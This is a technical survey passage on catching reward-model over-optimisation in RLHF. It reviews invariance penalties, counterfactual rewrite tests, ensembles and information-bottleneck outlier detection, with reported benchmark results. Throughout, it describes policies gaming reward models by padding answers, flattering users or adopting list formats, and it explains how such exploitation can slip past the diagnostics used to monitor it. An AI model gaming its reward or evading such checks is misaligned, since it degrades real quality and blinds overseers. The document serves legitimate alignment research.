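Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, brought the idea to language models, and their method needs no record of where the data came from. Reinforcement learning with PPO, the standard algorithm, already trains a second network called the critic to estimate future reward. The researchers added a classifier to the critic that sorts prompts and answers into two groups, and trained it to make the groups' average rewards as different as possible. The policy then maximises

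$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta_{\text{policy}}\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2),$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the average rewards in the two groups. The classifier keeps looking for a split that exposes uneven performance, and the policy keeps trying to even it out. The method also applies a stronger KL penalty to answers in the high-reward group, to discourage the policy from over-optimising easy cases.

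They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged its answers better or worse than those of a model trained using PPO with an ordinary KL penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Version | Harmful prompts, win / lose | Requests for help, win / lose | Summaries, win / lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, $\beta_{\text{policy}} = 0.01$ | 40.4% / 25.9% | 29.5% / 6.7% | 34.1% / 17.7% |
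| No group penalty | 31.1% / 30.1% | 23.4% / 19.5% | 29.3% / 24.4% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 35.2% / 28.5% | 24.6% / 9.2% | 31.3% / 22.9% |
| Full method, $\beta_{\text{policy}} = 1$ | 27.4% / 36.9% | 21.6% / 11.2% | 23.7% / 33.3% |

The full method had similar results with human judges, winning 38.7% of comparisons on the harmful prompts and losing 25.8%. The group penalty accounts for most of the improvement, which is reasonable evidence that it helps training.

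The invariance penalty is much weaker evidence that an invariance test could warn of over-optimisation, because it equalises the reward model's own scores and does not use human choices. Suppose two groups have average scores of 3 and 1, so the variance between the averages is 1. If the policy learns to pad its answers and every score rises by 1, the variance stays the same. If padding instead adds 0.5 to the first group's scores and 1.5 to the second's, the variance falls to 0.25, so the gap narrows while the policy exploits the reward model.

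A large gap would not mean much either, since the classifier searches for the most uneven split. If scores follow a normal distribution, dividing the answers at the median produces two groups whose averages differ by 1.6 standard deviations. A gap can also arise because some prompts are easier than others.

The last row of the table shows that with a hundred times the penalty, the policy lost more often than it won on harmful prompts and summaries. Zheng and colleagues don't report the gap for that run, but the stronger penalty presumably narrowed it, so a narrower gap can accompany worse answers.

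*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) explains how this can happen. It considers a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the losses in two contexts, one with reliable labels and one with noisy labels. If the loss is 0.2 in the reliable context and 0.6 in the noisy one, the variance is 0.04. Raising the reliable loss to 0.4 makes the model worse but cuts the variance to 0.01. If the objective is the average loss plus $\lambda$ times the variance, the worse model has the lower objective whenever $\lambda$ is above about 3.3. The paper's remedy is to hold the reliable context fixed when computing the penalty's gradient, so that the penalty only changes the noisy one. Similarly, a developer who treats a gap between sources as a warning sign could track each source's error as well as the gap.

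### Invariance to a list of features

Other methods require the reward to ignore particular features, such as length, instead of comparing sources. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) call their method PRISM, but it is unrelated to the public data set of that name. They note that methods such as IRM need labels for the spurious attributes of each example, which are often hard to get for preference data. They therefore measure each answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, and ask GPT-4o to rate qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10.

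In theory, PRISM treats making an answer longer or more flattering as a transformation that should leave its reward unchanged. A kernel, which is a measure of similarity, could enforce this by averaging over all such transformations, but nobody can compute that average exactly. The version they train uses the measured features instead. For each pair of answers it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K\big) \quad\text{plus}\quad \lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2,$$

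where $\Delta r$ is the score gap, $\Phi_j$ is one of the measured features, and $K$ is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when they differ. The first term makes the model learn slightly more from pairs that are alike in length and tone. With $\lambda_1$ at its maximum of 0.1 and a score gap of 1, a matched pair has about 7.5% more influence than it would in ordinary training. The second term acts more directly, by penalising any correlation between the score and a feature within a batch.

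An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained this way on about 796,000 comparisons scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. An ordinary reward model of the same size scored 83.6%, and the best rival method scored 87.0%. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to style, PRISM had the highest average, 71.0%, but scored only 46.9% on the hardest level, which is worse than guessing. The best rival scored 53.0% on that level. The paper gives no error bars, so the small leads over rivals could be due to chance.

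The resulting scores were almost uncorrelated with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. A developer could compute these correlations on the current policy's answers without new human labels, which makes them attractive as an alarm for over-optimisation. But some of the features may be legitimate signs of quality. Those that Ye and colleagues extract include GPT-4o's rating of helpfulness, which a reward model should presumably track. They acknowledge that the method depends on knowing the shortcuts in advance.

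Training against the correlations also makes them less useful for monitoring. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that diagnostics come under optimisation pressure when they are used in the loss or to decide when to stop training. A reward model trained to ignore length may show no correlation with it while the policy exploits another feature that nobody listed. PRISM's tests would probably have missed such exploitation, because some of the policies used best-of-8 sampling, which adds a KL divergence of only about 1.2, and the paper doesn't track quality as optimisation increases.

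A reward model can depend on a feature even when its scores are completely uncorrelated with that feature. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort answers into bins by a named feature, such as length, and penalise differences between the bins' score distributions. They note that equal distributions are necessary but not sufficient for the invariance they want. Suppose half the questions are about coding and half are casual chat. A reward model gives long answers +1 on coding and −1 on chat, and gives short answers the reverse. Both bins then contain equal numbers of +1s and −1s, so the penalty is zero, but switching an answer between long and short changes its score by 2.

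Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the features. Their model, CausalRM, splits its internal representation of an answer into a causal part, which alone determines the reward, and a non-causal part. A second network is trained to predict human preferences from the non-causal part, and training removes from that part the information useful for this prediction. A third network reconstructs the original representation from both parts, so that the split doesn't discard information.

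It is hard to see why this would separate quality from length. If annotators in the training data favour long answers, length helps predict their choices, so the objective tends to move it into the causal part. Limiting how much information that part can hold might exclude weak shortcuts, and Yang and colleagues report less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. But the loss uses one pool of comparisons, and nothing in it distinguishes stable predictors from unstable ones. The survey describes the split as a diagnostic signal of proxy exploitation, but no one has tested whether it corresponds to a decline in quality.

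### Reasons given with preferences

People can also give reasons for their preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such reasons to train reward functions for simulated robots. In the main test, a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, so colour perfectly predicted the preferred behaviour within each task. The researchers then swapped the colours.

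Their method, ReCouPLe, converts the reason ("the cube is larger") into a vector $\psi$ with a fixed language model. It splits the representation $\varphi$ of each trajectory into a part along $\psi$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$\varphi_\parallel = \frac{\varphi^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \varphi_\perp = \varphi - \varphi_\parallel.$$

Multiplying each part by a vector for the task description gives two rewards, $r_\parallel$ and $r_\perp$. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only $r_\parallel$, so the stated reason has to explain the preference. The stricter of two versions also penalises the squared difference in $r_\perp$ between the two trajectories, to keep anything else from explaining the preference.

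The reason alone would not rule out colour, because the network that produces $\varphi$ could put redness in the direction of $\psi$. Using the same reason for both tasks seems to prevent this. Redness in that direction would predict choices correctly in the picking task but wrongly in the placing task, while size predicts them correctly in both. The tasks therefore play much the same role as environments in IRM. An ordinary model trained on both tasks can still use colour, because it can learn to favour red in one and blue in the other.

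The table gives the reward functions' accuracy after the colour swap, for training sets of different sizes. The second method uses the reasons as extra labels, without splitting the representation.

| Task and method | 200 comparisons per task | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, no reasons | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Picking, reasons as extra labels | 54.0% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
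| Picking, ReCouPLe | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Placing, no reasons | 66.7% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Placing, reasons as extra labels | 73.3% | 72.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Placing, ReCouPLe | 74.7% | 84.7% | 94.0% | 92.0% |

ReCouPLe was more accurate than both baselines at every dataset size. Hwang and colleagues say that the baselines gain little from more comparisons because these merely reinforce the spurious feature, but their results support this only in part. On the placing task, both baselines did slightly worse with 2,000 comparisons than with 1,000. On the picking task, the baseline without reasons gained 12 points between the smallest and largest sets, and the one with extra labels gained 22, more than ReCouPLe's 18. Each figure comes from only three training runs, so changes of a few points mean little.

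Collecting reasons need not be very expensive, because not every comparison needs one. With reasons for only a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons, ReCouPLe's accuracy on the picking task was 78.3%, against 82.0% with reasons for all of them. However, the reasons were synthetic and always correct. A person who prefers a flattering answer is unlikely to write "because it agreed with me" and may well call it more helpful, so in a case like the GPT-4o update, stated reasons would be a poor guide to why people preferred an answer.

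The paper contains the closest thing to a test of a warning signal. In a second set of robot tasks, the reward functions' accuracy under changed conditions had a correlation of 0.924 with the success of policies trained on them. Hwang and colleagues conclude that this accuracy reliably indicates whether a reward function has learned the true cause of the preferences. However, the correlation is based on only four training methods, and measuring the accuracy requires labelled comparisons from the changed conditions. The analysis also used each policy's final success, so it can't show whether a warning would have come before the policy began to get worse.

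### No direct test of an invariance alarm

A search of papers published since January 2025 found no study that tests whether a gap between feedback sources gives warning of falling true quality. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) comes close. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features, to find features that make a reward model's preferences unstable. But it leaves monitoring those features during policy training to future work. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an alarm could detect falling quality, but their alarm measured quality directly instead of using an invariance gap.

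The gold-reward design would let researchers run the missing experiment with fairly few resources. They could simulate two annotator pools that value quality equally but length differently, and train an ordinary reward model on both. At each policy checkpoint, they could label new pairs of answers according to each pool's preferences and measure how much the pools' preference rates differ for pairs with the same score gap. Comparing this difference with the gold reward would show whether it grew before quality peaked, and if so, how long before. Researchers should not penalise the difference in the training loss, since the penalty could keep it small even if the policy were over-optimising.

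Such an experiment would also need at least 59 healthy runs to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, even if none of them set off the alarm. Some runs should use pools that favour length equally, to count the cases the test would miss.

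## Rewriting answers to test what a reward model responds to

A developer with only one feedback source can still test a suspected shortcut by changing one attribute of an answer, such as its length, while keeping the content the same, and measuring how much the reward model's score changes. Because the edit creates the difference directly, the test doesn't depend on differences that happen to exist between feedback sources.

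### Counterfactual invariance

Let $T$ be a prompt together with its answer, let $Z$ be an attribute of the answer, and let $T(z)$ be the version that would have existed if the attribute had had the value $z$. Using a definition that Veitch and colleagues proposed in 2021, Wang and colleagues call a reward model counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z'.$$

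Invariance to length means that a 100-word answer and a 200-word answer with the same content must get the same score. The condition applies to each answer separately, so a model that overrates some long answers and underrates others fails it even if the errors average out.

A reward model can pass a rewriting test and still fail a comparison of feedback sources, or the reverse. For example, the score from a model that judges only quality doesn't change with length, but the model fails the comparison if some annotators often choose at random. If all the sources favour length equally, a model that scores only length passes the comparison, even though lengthening an answer changes its score.

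Rewriting can therefore expose a bias that all raters share, which a comparison of sources would miss. However, someone has to name the attribute first, whereas comparing sources can show that a score relies on something unstable before anyone knows what it is. The rewriting test uses no labels, so it doesn't depend on modularity, but it does require an editor that can change one attribute and nothing else.

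### The same answer at two lengths

Suppose a reward model gives a short answer with a typo a score of 1.0. Extra length alone would add 0.2, and correcting the typo would add 0.4. A language model asked to lengthen the answer also corrects the typo, so the long version scores 1.6. A developer who attributes the whole 0.6 difference to length would conclude, under the Bradley–Terry model, that length alone wins 65% of comparisons, when the true figure is 55%.

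Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, remove this error by rewriting twice. The language model shortens the long version again, which gives a short answer without the typo and a score of 1.4. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct difference of 0.2. If $\text{Re}(y, z)$ is the rewrite of answer $y$ with attribute value $z$, the estimate for an answer that starts out short is

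$$\delta = r\big(\text{Re}(y, \text{long})\big) - r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, \text{long}), \text{short})\big).$$

An answer that starts out long goes through the same steps in the opposite order. The overall estimate is the average over all answers.

A single rewrite is sometimes enough. In the example, a long answer with the same typo scores 1.2 and its corrected short version scores 1.4, which gives an estimate of −0.2. If short and long answers are equally common and have the same number of typos, the two errors cancel and the average is 0.2. The estimate is wrong when one group has more typos than the other.

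Reber and colleagues tested such a case with film reviews. They measured the effect of beginning a review with a vowel, which should not change its score, and inserted typos only into the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Over the whole data set, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added typos, as did a simple comparison of the original reviews, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

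Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two conditions. The editor's unintended changes must be equally likely whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and their effect on the score must not depend on the attribute. The first condition is doubtful when the attribute is length. Suppose the language model adds a useful example whenever it lengthens an answer and removes it whenever it shortens one. If the example raises the score by 0.3, the two rewritten versions score 1.9 and 1.4. The estimated effect of length is then 0.5 instead of 0.2, and testing more answers won't correct the error. A developer would have to read some of the rewrites to notice it, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging rewrites is subjective.

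On several highly ranked reward models, the simple comparison gave a much larger effect of length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from longer answers being better in other ways. Singhal and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.72 between score and length, which may overstate the effect of length for the same reason. One reward model designed to correct another's length bias had improved less than the simple comparison implied, and may have started to penalise complexity.

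Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use rewrites to flag individual comparisons. They generate several versions of each answer with the same content but different lengths, and use a classifier to check that the meaning is unchanged. If more than half of the versions reverse the reward model's ranking, they flag the pair as length-biased. Whether a pair is flagged depends on how close the two original scores were, as well as on length bias. If length can change a score by 0.5, it can reverse a gap of 0.3 but not a gap of 2. The share of flagged pairs could therefore change during training just because the gaps had changed, so the average change in score is better to monitor.

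### Training on altered comparisons

Altered answers can also serve as training data. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of this approach, left the answers as they were and changed the prompts. It divides the influences on a person's choice into artefacts, such as length or bold text, that depend only on the answers, and a signal that depends on the prompt. It shows that ordinary training can't always separate the two, because if an artefact and the signal always rise and fall together, a model that relies on either one fits the data equally well.

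They add comparisons that use answers to other prompts. They label an answer to the given prompt as better than an answer to another prompt, and they label two answers to other prompts as a tie. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers and the win rate is corrected for length, a policy trained with the new reward model had a win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained with the ordinary one.

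The method doesn't require a list of artefacts, but it assumes that anything independent of the prompt is irrelevant, so correct grammar would count as an artefact. Liu and colleagues' claim that the added comparisons eliminate the influence of artefacts also seems too strong, because a flexible network could ignore length when both answers are off topic and still reward it when they are on topic.

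*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROME, a method that adds rewritten answers to a reward model's training data without requiring the developer to name any spurious features. For each question, a language model lists the attributes that ought to determine quality, such as accuracy. It then rewrites existing answers to be better or worse on one of these attributes, and the reward model learns to rank the versions accordingly. CROME also presents pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties, much as Liu and colleagues do.

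Srivastava and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor. The table compares its accuracy with that of an ordinary reward model and one trained using RRM.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| reWordBench, which alters wording or format but not meaning | 60.0% | 64.7% | 73.1% |
| RewardBench pairs whose correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |

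The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. In the paper's example, the language model lists conciseness among the attributes, so CROME trains the reward model to prefer some shorter versions. A model that had only learned to prefer shorter answers would also do well on pairs whose correct answer is shorter. The reWordBench results are more convincing, with gains on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, although accuracy was 31% lower when code was appended.

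CROME assumes that the language model can identify the attributes that matter for each question, and that these attributes affect true quality in the same way whoever does the labelling. The choice of attributes matters, since accuracy dropped when Srivastava and colleagues replaced them with five that are usually spurious, including emoji and length. With a weaker editor, CROME's accuracy on RewardBench was 85.2%, still higher than RRM's.

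Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, train on ties, which are pairs of answers that differ only by an edit to spurious features. The model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both versions equally, so they select the ties with the largest score gaps. This reduces reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection does, but with fewer ties.

### Invariance without rewrites

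Wang and colleagues consider rewrites too hard to obtain for RLHF, since a 100-word answer may have no natural 50-word equivalent. They instead group existing answers into bins and penalise score differences between the bins, measured with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). One version of the penalty compares all the answers, and a conditional version compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers and rejected answers only with other rejected ones.

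Their test of sycophancy shows why this choice matters. In a data set of 1,727 examples, they put the phrase "Yes, you are right." before 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. A policy trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 92.7% of test prompts. This share fell to 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

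Suppose a perfect reward model gives every chosen answer +1 and every rejected answer −1. Answers with the phrase average 0.6 and answers without it average −0.6, so the unconditional penalty is above zero even though the model's scores don't depend on the phrase. Among the chosen answers alone, the average is +1 with or without the phrase, and the conditional penalty is zero. Wang and colleagues treat equal score distributions as a necessary condition for counterfactual invariance, but they are necessary only if the attribute is unrelated to quality in the data.

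The test is also easier than avoiding real sycophancy. The user in every prompt suggests the correct answer, so the test requires removing a stock phrase but never disagreeing with a user who is wrong.

Results on other attributes were mixed. In restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty reduced a measure of price-mention bias from 18.9 to 0.5, and accuracy on reviews that mentioned price rose from 71% to 99%. In film reviews, the conditional penalty lowered average accuracy on reviews that mentioned music, acting or comedy from 73.9% to 57.6%, while the unconditional version raised it to 88.0%. On length, both versions outperformed an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. The method's main requirement is that someone must name the attribute and measure it in every answer. For demographic bias, Wang and colleagues had to sort the data into 60 groups.

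CausalRM, Yang and colleagues' method, has no such requirement, but its split into causal and non-causal parts assumes that whatever predicts people's choices also causes them. They used preference data on mathematics and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue data. On data like the training data, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.1% for mathematics and from 70.6% to 72.3% for dialogue. On other data sets, it rose by 2.6 points for both.

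They also tested an inserted phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", which preceded 80% of the chosen answers in training and 20% of the rejected ones. In testing, it appeared at random before 30% of chosen and rejected answers alike. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than without the phrase, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. InfoRM, an earlier method that similarly limits how much information it can hold but has no causal split, lost only 4.0 points, so much of CausalRM's robustness probably comes from the limit on its causal part.

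The mathematics experiment trained policies against the reward models and used final-answer accuracy to measure true quality. Before reinforcement learning, the policy solved 66.9% of the problems. It reached 67.8% with the ordinary reward model and 74.0% with CausalRM, but fell to 48.0% with InfoRM. As training against InfoRM continued, predicted reward and accuracy diverged sharply. InfoRM had resisted an inserted phrase in dialogue, but it failed badly on mathematics. The two tests used separately trained reward models, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to generalise from one attribute and one task.

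Yang and colleagues tested whether length affected scores by comparing the average scores of existing answers in different length ranges. CausalRM's averages varied very little, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other reward models tended to give longer answers lower scores. But nobody edited the answers, and Reber and colleagues found this kind of simple comparison unreliable. Longer solutions may have scored lower because they came from harder problems.

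### Biases in current reward models

In 2026, Fein and colleagues tested how edits to answers changed the scores given by five public reward models, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. One edit added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer. A score need not be invariant to this edit. Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. But all five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

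A second edit added a suggested answer to the user's question. The table covers only questions whose answers the reward model had ranked correctly without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Chose the user's answer when it was wrong | Chose the user's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |
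| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 58% | >99% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |

If suggestions had no effect, the two columns would contain 0% and 100%. The last column serves as a control, because a bias towards agreement can't explain why a reward model rejects the user's correct answer. Skywork-Llama, the leaderboard's top model, did so 11% of the time on questions it had previously got right. Some of its 31% may therefore come from a general sensitivity to prompt changes. A bias towards agreement is a much more convincing explanation for AllenAI-Llama's results.

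Fein and colleagues partly corrected some of these biases without retraining. They averaged a model's internal activity over long answers and over short ones, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length, and removed it. The same method reduced the bias against hedging and, for some models, a bias towards answers in particular positions. It didn't work for sycophancy, because making a model agree less with wrong suggestions also made it agree less with correct ones. All five models' scores also correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's style.

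*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for edits that reverse a reward model's ranking without changing which answer people would prefer. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o reworded the parts that most affected the score, for up to 15 rounds. Depending on the model, the search succeeded for 31% to 53% of the harmlessness pairs that the model had first ranked correctly, and for 28% to 64% of those on questions about common misconceptions.

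These figures show how often a damaging paraphrase exists, not how often ordinary rewording would cause an error. Searching for damaging paraphrases may still be closer to over-optimisation than averaging over random edits, because policy training also selects for whatever raises the score. Another set of edits added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one, and reversed between 24% and 99% of rankings. Those results are harder to interpret, since warning readers that an answer may be misleading arguably makes it worse.

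The same study trained a classifier on the reward model's internal features to detect when an edit had reversed a pair's ranking. For one reward model, the classifier was 94.6% accurate on GPT-4o's paraphrases but only 72.5% accurate on Claude's. It had evidently learned something about GPT-4o's style, so it could be even less accurate on text from a changing policy.

### Rewrite tests as a flag

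A rewrite test needs no human labels, and the editing is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. At that rate, testing one attribute on 1,000 answers of similar length would cost a few dollars per checkpoint. If the effect on the score has a standard deviation of 1 across answers, 1,000 answers would be enough to estimate the average effect to within about 0.06.

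The reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so repeating the test on the same answers would give the same result. The developer therefore has to edit answers from the current policy. This also avoids the lack of common support that weakened Singhal and colleagues' analysis of length, because an editor can shorten answers that the policy now writes only at length.

Suppose the average answer has grown from 100 to 230 tokens and the average score has risen by 1. If cutting the new answers back to 100 tokens without losing content lowers their score by 0.8, length explains most of the gain. This doesn't show over-optimisation, because the remaining 0.2 may be a real improvement. But the developer could track the score of the shortened answers during training. If it began to fall while the ordinary score kept rising, the answers would be getting longer while losing other qualities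 that the reward model rewards, which would be a more specific warning than a high sensitivity to length.

Sensitivity to edits would be a poor sign of over-optimisation on its own. Fein and colleagues found biases related to length and hedging in all five reward models, so an alarm that went off whenever an edit changed the score would go off in every run, whether or not it was over-optimised.

A sensitive reward model doesn't always do damage, either. Padding an answer strongly affected the rankings in Fein and colleagues' tests. But among 64 ordinary answers to the same maths question, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged only 0.08. Removing the length direction brought the correlation close to zero, but the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The answers apparently didn't vary enough in padding for the bias to matter much.

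Improving the reward model may also change the policy less than expected. CROME was about 20 points more accurate than the ordinary reward model when the correct answer was much shorter, but the policy trained on its judgements wrote answers only 4% shorter on AlpacaEval 2. Reber and colleagues do not establish how a reward model's sensitivities affect a policy.

Moya and colleagues measure the policy itself. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ as the reward for an answer. They average the squared gap between the two rewards over pairs of answers that differ only in spurious features. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.3 means training has multiplied the odds of one version against the other by $e^3$, or about 20. A developer could calculate the same change in odds for a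 policy trained by RLHF, using only the probabilities that the policy and its starting model assign to the two versions. This would show whether training had made the longer version more likely relative to the shorter one, but not whether the policy often writes such answers.

All these measurements cover only the attributes that someone chose to vary. A rewrite test for length alone would have missed the overconfidence that followed Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty. A policy can exploit a reward model only by changing its answers, so comparing answers from early and late checkpoints would help a developer decide what to test next. But the change may be hard to describe in an instruction to an editor, particularly if it affects substance more than style.

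## Warnings from ensembles and latent outliers

A developer can watch for signs of over-optimisation without naming an attribute or having separate feedback sources. Two such signs are disagreement between reward models and answers that look unlike the starting model's. Checking for either takes no new human labels, so an invariance test is worth the extra effort only if it detects over-optimisation earlier, raises fewer false alarms or reveals more about the cause.

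### Disagreement between reward models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Anthropic, 2022) divided its comparisons at random into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. It optimised policies against the first model and used the second only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

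To see what this gap measures, write the two models' scores for an answer as

$$r_A = q + b + e_A, \qquad r_B = q + b + e_B,$$

where $q$ is true quality, $b$ is any bias that both models learned, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ are each model's own errors. Quality and the shared bias cancel in $r_A - r_B$. The gap therefore shows how far the policy has exploited errors peculiar to the first model, and it can grow while quality is still rising. A fall in the second model's score is a better sign of over-optimisation, but even that will not appear if the shared bias rises as fast as quality falls.

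Random halves of one data set share almost every bias in the labels. In the original two-pool example, the longer answer won 90% of the time in one pool and 80% in the other. Two length-only models trained on random halves of the combined data would both score the longer answer about 1.73 points higher, so padding would raise both scores equally. Models trained on each pool separately would score it 2.20 and 1.39 points higher, so padding would raise one score more than the other. Comparing real sources can therefore reveal a bias that a random split misses, provided the sources differ in that bias. But a gap between real sources can also come from noisier annotators or different tastes, which a random split balances out.

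Both designs train each model on only part of the data, whereas ensembles can train every member on all of it. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. When a policy maximised the average of the five scores, the variance among them almost tripled during training. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the variance started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5. On noisy data, the variance would therefore exceed a threshold chosen on clean data from the start, so a developer would have to compare each run with its own starting variance.

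Coste and colleagues mainly used the variance as a penalty, subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. With this penalty, the variance rose by only about 20% in the noisy runs. But reinforcement learning on the penalised reward still over-optimised somewhat without a KL penalty, so a nearly flat variance is weak evidence that a run isn't over-optimising. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the over-optimisation, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered final quality. Their analysis of disagreement tracks the average variance over training, so it doesn't show whether the answers the ensemble disagreed on were worse than the others.

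Errors that all the members share are a more basic problem. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles reduced but did not eliminate reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors. Members from separate pretraining runs made a better ensemble than members that differed only in fine-tuning. Policies still picked up habits that every member overrated, such as writing answers as lists.

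Suppose the shared part of the error has a variance of 0.9 and each model's own part has a variance of 0.1. The average of five models then has an error variance of $0.9 + 0.1/5 = 0.92$, but the expected variance among the five scores is only 0.08, so the scores would be close together even when they shared a large error.

### Outliers behind an information bottleneck

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, look for unusual answers instead of disagreement. Their reward model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it, and training limits how much information the list can hold. The ideal objective is

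$$\max\ I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the text, $S$ the compressed representation and $Y$ the human choice. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours whatever helps to predict the choice, and the second penalises any other information about the text. This is an information bottleneck.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so Miao and colleagues optimise a bound. For each number in the list, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the score depends on a random draw from that normal distribution. The penalty for each number is its KL divergence from a standard normal distribution,

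$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\big).$$

A number that ignores the answer has $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ and incurs no penalty. One with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ incurs a penalty of 2.3, or 0.23 after multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$, the best setting in the InfoRM tests. An undecided reward model has a loss of only 0.69, so a feature must improve predictions considerably to outweigh this penalty. As with CausalRM, weak shortcuts should drop out, but a strong preference for length in the labels would remain. However, policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained against an ordinary reward model, so the bottleneck seems to have removed at least some of the length bias.

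The warning signal, the cluster separation index, compares the policy's answers with the starting model's inside this compressed representation. A standard algorithm first groups the policy's answers into clusters. For each cluster $C_i$, the developer finds the centre and its distance $d_i$ to the nearest answer from the starting model, then computes

$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i.$$

If 1,000 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 500. If 100 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 20, the index rises to 2,450. Scattered outliers are harder to detect. The usual implementation of the clustering algorithm gives all isolated points the same label, and the published pseudocode treats that label as one cluster. Outliers on opposite sides of the ordinary answers could therefore have a shared centre close to those answers and add little to the index.

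When Miao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts and stayed high. They repeated the measurement on 16 prompt sets, including AlpacaFarm, TruthfulQA and WebGPT, and each time the index jumped when outliers appeared. That agreement is partly guaranteed, because the index measures outliers in the same representation. GPT-4 provided more independent evidence by marking answers as over-optimised if they were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off the point. Most of the marked answers lay far from the starting model's.

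This standard is narrow, since an answer that flattered the user or stated a falsehood confidently could pass all three of GPT-4's criteria. The 16 sets also tested the same few policies on different prompts, so they can't show how often the index would jump in a run without over-optimisation. Miao and colleagues ran gold-reward simulations, in which the gold score fell when policies were optimised against an ordinary reward model and kept rising when they were optimised against InfoRM. But they tested the index on policies trained with human preference data, which had no gold score.

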